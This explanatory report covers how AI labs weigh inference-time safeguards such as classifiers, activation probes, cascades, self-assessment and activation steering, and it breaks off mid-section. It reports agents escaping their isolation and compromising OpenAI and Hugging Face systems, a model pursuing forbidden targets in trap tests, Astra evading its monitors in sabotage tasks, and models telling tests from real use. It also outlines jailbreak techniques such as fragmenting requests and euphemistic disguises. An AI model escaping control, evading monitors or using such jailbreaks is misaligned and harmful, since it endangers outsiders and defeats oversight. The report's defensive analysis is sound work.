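# How frontier AI labs should decide which inference-time safety interventions to deploy

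## The choice a lab faces when it adds a safeguard to a running model

An inference-time safety intervention, or safeguard, is a measure that acts while a deployed AI model processes a request and does not require retraining the model. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, use several kinds. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads an exchange and scores how likely it is to be harmful. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the internal numbers the main model computes as it runs. Activation steering changes those numbers to make a behaviour more or less likely. A lab can apply a safeguard to selected users or requests, or to all of a model's traffic.

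Safeguards use computing power and engineers' time. They can slow answers down or make them worse, and they block some people who meant no harm. But they also lower the chance that the model does serious damage or helps somebody else do it. A lab has to decide which safeguards are worth running with poor information about almost every quantity involved.

### What happens when a model answers

Inference is the use of a model after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the example of a person asking an AI system to plan a trip. The system first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model transforms these lists into a more abstract representation of the text. These intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the last layer's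 activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each token soon after the model produces it.

When a model streams its answer, a safety check that waits for the complete answer comes too late to withhold the beginning. Timing matters even more for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of an agent's output is commands that take effect outside the conversation, and these may be impossible to undo once they have run.

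A safeguard can act at four points along this path. At the input, a classifier reads the request. It can run in parallel with the main model, so it need not delay the first token (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). But it checks only what the user wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking fragments, scattered them through code and told the model to put them together.

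A probe can reuse activations the model has already computed, so it needs very little extra compute, and steering can change those activations before they affect the next token. An output classifier can score tokens in batches as they appear and stop the response. It works better if it also reads the request, because attackers in the same tests got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which seems harmless without the request.

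The last place for a safeguard is the log, after the answer has gone out. A check there cannot take back the answer, but the lab can close an account or use what it learns to repair its other safeguards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Since June 2026, this method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. When people review the logs, the main difficulty is volume. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

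The lab must separately choose what happens after a safeguard flags a request. It can refuse the request or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model. It can also use a cascade, in which a first check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more. Another option is to pause the work. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a program is calling the model directly, the task stops. The same mistaken flag can therefore delay one customer by a few seconds and make another lose a long piece of work.

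### How safeguards differ from safety training

Safety training changes the model itself. After the main training run, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not, which adjusts the model's weights, the internal connection strengths that determine its behaviour. The model then refuses many harmful requests without any other system running alongside it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a paper by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, likewise classes data filtering and post-training as model-level measures, and monitoring and access control as deployment measures.

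Labs both train models to refuse harmful requests and add safeguards around the models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described three layers against cyber misuse of its model GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection. With training alone, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported. The classifiers have to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, so their value depends on the model. Astra's better training leaves them less to catch, but each miss is more dangerous because Astra is also more capable.

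In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI describes alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, as the "primary lever" against unauthorized actions by the model, and monitoring as an additional layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues list practical drawbacks of relying on training alone: possible side effects on the model's performance, extra complexity in an already complex training process, and less freedom to patch. A lab that learns of a new attack can update a separate classifier without changing the model its customers use.

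### Three groups of harm

Most safeguards of this kind began as defenses against catastrophic misuse, in which somebody uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer systems that many people depend on. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI now judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But only the worst cyberattacks are rare. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organizations. Zhang and colleagues write that by September 2026 criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

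A model can take unauthorized actions without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced, when the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An input classifier that looks for malicious requests would have had little to detect, because the evidence was in the agents' actions.

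Other harms are more frequent and smaller than a pandemic, such as damaging replies to people in distress, though even one such reply can lead to a death. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode for ChatGPT in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and the linked parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect its safeguards because alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that only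 accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced a notice.

More testing can settle that kind of dispute. Conversations with distressed users happen every day, so a lab can count bad replies before and after a change, or give the safeguard to a random half of users and compare the two groups. The relevant measure is the safeguard's average performance, since raising the share of bad replies caught from 80% to 90% halves the number that get through.

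Averages are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. Labs have no series of past disasters from which to estimate a rate, and the people they most need to stop are looking for gaps in the safeguard. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, the share of ordinary attempts the safeguard used to catch is little reassurance. But most would-be attackers may give up early, in which case even a safeguard with gaps does a lot of good. Labs have to reason from threat models (explicit accounts of who might attack and how) and from red-teaming, in which hired testers try to break the system.

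A lab can at least test for unauthorized actions by giving a model the opportunity to take them. OpenAI built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident and gave its models very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Good conduct in a staged test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Unauthorized actions can also cause harm inside the lab before release, where safeguards on customers' traffic don't help. Speed matters more for these harms than for others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

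### Recall, false positives, uplift and residual risk

Suppose a model handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A safeguard flags 80 of the harmful exchanges and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 1%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, only 80 of the 10,079 flags are correct, or about one in 126, because harmless exchanges so outnumber harmful ones. This is why classifier developers care so much about very low rates. At 0.05%, the safeguard would wrongly flag 500 exchanges instead of 9,999. Both rates have counterparts in practice. The self-assessment described by Zhang and colleagues caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate, while the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of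 real traffic in total. Nobody has a perfect list of the harmful exchanges in real traffic, so the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own.

Now suppose the 100 harmful exchanges come from 100 different people, all trying to make the same poison. Without the model, 2 of them would succeed, compared with 5 if they had the model without safeguards. Uplift is the harmful ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could get without it, which here means 3 additional successes per 100 people. If the safeguard permanently stops 80 people, only 20 still get the uplift, and the expected number of additional successes falls from 3 to 0.6. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. Stopping the 2 people who would have succeeded anyway is a job for the police, because no safeguard on this model would prevent their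 success.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people who are blocked are stopped for good. If each of the 100 can try five times, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of slipping through, about 67 eventually get an answer and the residual risk rises back to about 2. Real attackers also learn between attempts, which raises the risk further, though labs reduce it by closing accounts. Recall per exchange is therefore only a starting point for estimating how much harm a safeguard prevents.

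### The basic comparison

A safeguard is worth deploying when the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than everything it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > compute + delay + lost capability + blocked legitimate use + engineering

Here p₀ is the probability of the harm over some period, such as a year, without the safeguard, p₁ is the probability with it, and H is the size of the harm in the same units as the costs. For frequent harms, expected numbers of incidents replace the two probabilities, and H is the harm per incident. If a safeguard works against several harms, its benefit includes the reduction in each. The lab must estimate p₀ with its other safeguards already running. Labs layer safeguards so that one can fail without disaster, and a new one can reduce only the risk that the others leave.

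A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on inference, so a safeguard that adds 1% to its computing costs $100 million a year. If the safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%, it prevents an expected $200 million of harm a year and pays for itself as long as its other costs stay below $100 million. If it lowers the probability only to 0.45%, the expected benefit is $50 million, which is less than the cost of the compute. It is hard to see what test could distinguish 0.3% from 0.45% for an event that has never happened.

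The other terms are also uncertain. Estimating H requires putting a price on lives. The value of p₀ depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how much the model helps them, and p₁ depends on how they respond to the safeguard. When the safeguard monitors the model's own conduct, p₁ also depends on the model. OpenAI found, for example, that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers have begun to explore structured methods for turning safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk.

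Labs know the computing cost of a safeguard best, since they can read it off their own bills, but it varies enormously with design. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added about 23% to computing costs, while *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% for their successor. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The harm from blocking legitimate use is much harder to measure, because a lab can count the requests it refused but cannot see what the users would have done with the answers.

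### Who pays and who is harmed

A lab that adds a safeguard pays for the computing and the engineers, and it loses some customers who tire of refusals. Most of the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent would fall on others. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to test agents with reduced safeguards, and the roughly thirty organizations targeted in the espionage campaign had no say in how Anthropic screened its traffic. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, most of the people killed would never have used that model.

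A lab that counted only its own losses would run too few safeguards. In the earlier example, the lab pays $100 million for compute to prevent $200 million of expected harm. If it expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard is worth $20 million to it, so it leaves the safeguard off. Competition also discourages safeguards, since the pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Courts can counter these incentives by requiring safeguards. California asked for such an order in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

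The gap is narrower for distressed users, who are often the lab's own customers or their children. In cybersecurity, a safeguard can also harm outsiders. If a classifier stops a security engineer from finding a flaw in a hospital's software, the patients stay exposed, and the lab loses at most a subscription. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop defensive security work. Counting outsiders' interests will often favor more safeguards, but in cybersecurity some of those interests weigh against them, because outsiders are also harmed by blocked legitimate use.

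## Classifiers and activation probes: how they work and what tests found

Between early 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers use, mostly by no longer running a compute-intensive classifier on everything and by reusing computation that the main model had already done. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since built safeguards on the same ideas, with more mixed results.

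### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. Two separate language models guarded Claude, one scoring the user's request and the other scoring the answer. They are named after the "constitution" Anthropic's researchers wrote to train them, a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. The researchers had Claude generate many example requests and answers of both kinds, translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. They also added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce wrongful refusals. When a new kind of attack appears, the lab can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect data from real misuse.

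Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With classifiers, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant.

People are better than automated tests at finding weaknesses. An earlier prototype had withstood 183 testers who spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but it refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then put the improved version online for a week as a public challenge. It held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had two advantages over real attackers: an automatic grader told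 them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the challenge, though it normally would have.

Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published that month, argued that the safeguards met the standard Anthropic's own policy sets for models with worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 people.

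### Scoring the request and the answer together

Each of the 2025 classifiers saw only half of the exchange, so attackers could get past them by disguising both halves, but the disguise also makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues ran two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get noticeably worse help with chemistry. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that a cleverer attack could preserve still more of the model's ability.

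Constitutional Classifiers++, the January 2026 successor, replaces the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then scores each new batch of answer tokens together with the request. The researchers used their existing input classifier on whole exchanges, with no special training. The new arrangement used about 50% more compute than the old one because a larger classifier now had to process the answers as well.

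To compare the designs, the researchers paid red-teamers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the 2025 design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to discover. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to discover.

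### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

Almost all traffic is harmless, and most of it is obviously harmless, so running the best available classifier on every exchange wastes most of the money spent on it. A cascade avoids this by running that classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

The first stage can be much less accurate than a classifier that has to decide alone. If it wrongly flags a question about school chemistry, the lab pays for a second check instead of refusing the user. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier red-teaming, and accept that about 10% of all traffic would go to the second stage.

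The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the second uses 1 unit on a tenth of them, for an average of 0.43 units per exchange. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier had, but part of that reduction came from switching to an updated second-stage model, which alone made a threefold difference. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as before.

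The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77% of the two stages' compute, even though it is the smaller model. Shrinking the second stage would therefore save little. To save much more, the lab needs a first stage that uses almost no compute.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns the main model's activations into a harm score with one multiplication per activation:

p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

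Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, which Cunningham and colleagues joined from all the model's layers. W is a list of weights learned in training, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Multiplying each activation by its weight, then adding the products and b, gives a number called the logit, which can be any size. The function σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful.

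A probe needs very little computation compared with a language model. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations the main model has already computed, while the external classifier has to process the text from scratch.

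A probe this simple is jumpy, and in live use one bad token is enough to stop an answer. The researchers made two changes to the training. They averaged the logit over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose a single odd word gets a logit of 16 while its fifteen neighbours get −2 each. Without averaging, the probe would put the probability of harm at almost 100%. Averaging the logits gives −0.875, which lowers the probability to 29%. A passage in which every token scores 2 still gets 88%. In deployment, the researchers use a running average that gradually fades out older tokens, because the server then has to store only one number between tokens.

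Their second change deals with an awkward fact about the training data. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is complete. Take two exchanges that begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half of the exchanges containing it have the label "harmful". So the researchers weighted the training penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently scores that point:

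w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The sum runs over all the scored positions, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on those with high scores. A position with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one at −5. The innocent paragraph therefore has almost no influence, and the probe can keep scoring it as innocent. But a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange draws a heavy penalty, which is right for a system where one flag blocks everything that follows.

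The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. That was better than the smaller external classifier and almost as good as the larger one. Leaving out either training change or using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, which matters a good deal if the customers are scientists.

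### The combined system

Averaging the probe's logit with the larger external classifier's logit stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also did better than averaging two external classifiers, probably because the probe makes different mistakes. Its scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, but a 50–50 mix did nearly as well as the best one.

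The final system puts these parts together. A probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, an external classifier scores the exchange too, and the decision depends on a weighted sum:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month to measure how often it would refuse. They compared all four designs as follows.

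| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
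| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

The fall in overhead is large and believable. The original overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic announced. That figure compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the 2025 test. When the researchers remeasured the 2025 design for this comparison, they got 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system flags more traffic than the two-stage cascade did, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. If the hypothetical lab with $10 billion of inference spending handles 200 billion exchanges a year, that difference amounts to 28 million more flagged exchanges.

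The robustness comparison rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the first and last designs were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the bounty scheme and the questions partway through. The table also makes the cascade look more robust than it was, because expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. It is reasonable to conclude that the final design is about as hard to break as the exchange classifier and uses a fortieth of the compute. It is much less clear whether it is harder to break, and the counts don't show how any of the designs would hold up against real attackers.

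### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Cybersecurity is difficult for any classifier because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend one, and both look like ordinary programming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes scored only the user's prompt, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, they instructed other copies of Gemini to classify the same prompts. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as this method.

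The researchers ranked the methods by a weighted average of their errors, though this average obscures some large differences. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier and lower than the 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite.

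| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using publicly known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

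Anthropic has argued that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker can control what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. The Gemini results support this for known jailbreaks but suggest the opposite for new disguises. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt. A harmful request of a few dozen tokens barely changes an average over a million, and this probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring token can find the attack, but among a million harmless tokens, one will often score high by chance. One probe of this type missed none of the attacks in long prompts but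 wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score.

A lab could also train the probe on long prompts. The researchers tried this and got slightly better results, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for such prompts do not fit in the chips' memory.

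In their cascade, which differs a little from Anthropic's, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model handles the uncertain middle. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash achieved alone, and a cascade of this kind could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its inference cost. The error bars are wide enough that the accuracy gain may not be real, but the saving certainly is, so a cascade that only matched Flash would still be good value. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

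### Pausing the answer in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes what the user experiences while a second check runs, which Anthropic's and Google's cascades leave open. OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for activation probes, to Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system ends the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm by the probe causes only a short wait.

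OpenAI uses this pausing system for higher-risk cases. All GPT-5.6 conversations also go through a cascade of classifiers. Anthropic trained its first stage to detect harmful exchanges, whereas OpenAI's first stage detects the topic and escalates anything related to the relevant areas of biology or cybersecurity. The second stage is a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to reason through OpenAI's policy, decide which category of threat, if any, an answer belongs to, and block high-risk answers. A topic filter is harder to evade, because an attacker must hide the conversation's subject as well as its purpose, but it also sends biologists' legitimate work questions to the second stage.

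OpenAI tested the whole cascade on a deliberately difficult set of borderline real conversations, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. The cascade caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, and it may well do better on everyday misuse because the test set was so difficult. OpenAI reported no false-positive rate with these figures, and they mean little without one, since a classifier could catch every case by flagging everything.

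The lower figure for cybersecurity fits the results of outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels and the safety reasoner's reasoning, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

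### Anthropic's self-assessment

Self-assessment, which Anthropic described in October 2026, reuses the whole model rather than just its activations, as probes do. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe the short form Claude fills in, which records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the form.

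Claude can give a second opinion on a conversation it has just taken part in with little extra computation, because of the key-value (KV) cache. This cache stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation for each new token. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the first word. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache still holds everything up to that point, so Claude only has to process one more instruction and write a few tokens. This takes less than 2% extra computation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

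At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5's recall is 78% overall and 94% for conversations that the stronger reference classifier considered high priority. 凤凰网 reports that across four sizes of model, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught almost as many such cases as before. This ability to detect new kinds of misuse is an advantage over probes, which learn to recognise the categories in their training set, for a lab that does not know what people will try next.

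Claude learns self-assessment in two stages. In the first, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applies the full safety rules and writes assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude trains only on the assessment text, so that it does not also learn to produce the harmful material above it. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards Claude for using the right format, naming the right type of harm, reporting correctly whether it refused, and giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

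Self-assessment performed poorly as a live barrier, cutting the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can learn from a block which message went too far, then rephrase it and try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment silently. Each night its systems group the flags by organisation and send accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. In one case, this process traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

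This approach also makes the 1% false-positive rate tolerable. That rate would be too high for a safeguard that refuses requests, but here a single mistaken flag blocks nothing, and the nightly grouping will usually filter it out because the same account doesn't produce several more.

### What a nearly free check ties the lab to

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations while the model is serving customers. A developer has that access for its own models, as does anyone running a model with published weights. A company that buys answers through an API receives only text, so it can put an external classifier around the model but must rely on the developer to add a probe.

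Probes also do not transfer between models. An activation that tends to rise when one model processes a question about toxins may be unrelated to toxins in the next, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Before every release, the lab has to run its labelled examples through the new model, record the activations, fit the weights and set the thresholds again. Fitting a linear probe takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data and found that more did not help. Recording activations takes far more resources when prompts are very long, so it is useful to have a probe that can learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

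An external classifier works on text, so it can stay in place when the model behind it changes. This is a good reason to keep one as the second stage even when a probe does most of the screening. If the probe for the new model is badly tuned, the lab can lower the probe's threshold for a few weeks and send more traffic to the classifier, though this costs more.

Self-assessment is even harder for Anthropic to change, because the ability is part of Claude's own weights. Anthropic can replace a probe overnight, but to improve self-assessment it must either reword the instruction or retrain the model that its customers use.

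Not every model needs activation classifiers. OpenAI left them off Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and used an updated version of its earlier topic classifiers to select Luna conversations for the safety reasoner to examine.

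## Activation steering: how it works and what tests found

Unlike a probe, activation steering changes the model's activations and therefore its answers. Running it on all traffic adds almost no compute but can alter every answer, including the great majority that needed no correction.

### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest way to find a steering direction is to compare two sets of examples. To make a model more polite, researchers would run it on polite answers and on rude ones, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering direction. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at that layer:

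h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength.

This example uses three activations, though a real layer has thousands. Suppose the activations average (4, 1, 0) over the polite answers and (1, 5, 0) over the rude ones. Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives (3, −4, 0), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8, 0). If the current activations are (2, 3, 1), steering with α = 2 adds 2v, which changes them to (3.2, 1.4, 1).

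The projection measures how far along the direction a set of activations lies. It is calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in v and adding the results. The average rude answer has a projection of −3.4, and the average polite one has a projection of 1.6. Steering raised the projection of the current activations from −1.2, near the midpoint between those averages, to 0.8, most of the way to the polite average.

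There are other ways to find v. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods, including one that uses a trained probe's weights as the direction and one that adjusts v until the wanted answers become more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open-weight models without labelled examples. They used the fixed vector that a single neuron adds to the activations, which worked about as well as trained methods.

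Changing α can change which behaviour a vector produces, as well as how strong the effect is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model to an unrelated one. These vectors were trained specifically to have these effects, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. Still, a lab that has tested a vector at one strength knows rather little about what it does at another.

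### Steering only when it is needed

Uniform steering affects answers unrelated to the problem it is meant to fix. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a story about an old man who lived in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model drifted into writing about programming. With a gate that weakened the steering on unrelated text, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

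The simplest gate is an on-off switch, used in conditional steering, which adds v only when a check on the activations passes a threshold. The check can be a probe or a measure of how closely the activations resemble a reference direction, as in a method called CAST.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a sliding scale instead. A small probe at each steered layer gives each token a value g between 0 and 1, and the software mixes the original and steered activations in that proportion. For simple additive steering, this comes to:

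h → h + gαv

With α = 2, a token with a g of 0.9 moves by 1.8 and a token with a g of 0.05 moves by 0.1. The researchers trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Like other linear probes, these add almost no computation.

The next comparison was limited to settings that reduced fluency by no more than 5% and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by no more than 3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, additive steering cut the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the sliding gate cut it to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy fell from 74.2% to about 73% in both cases. CAST reached 11.1% with no loss on MMLU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, however, CAST left toxicity at 14.1%, while steering with no gate cut it to 4.5%, so a gate that protects harmless answers can also miss much of the toxicity it is meant to catch.

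*Chain of Risk*, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), uses twenty gated directions, one for each of twenty safety principles such as privacy or child safety. Each direction runs from the average activations on unsafe examples to the average on safe ones. The software applies a direction only when the current activations are closer to the unsafe average, by some margin:

h → h + α × (sum of the directions whose gates are open)

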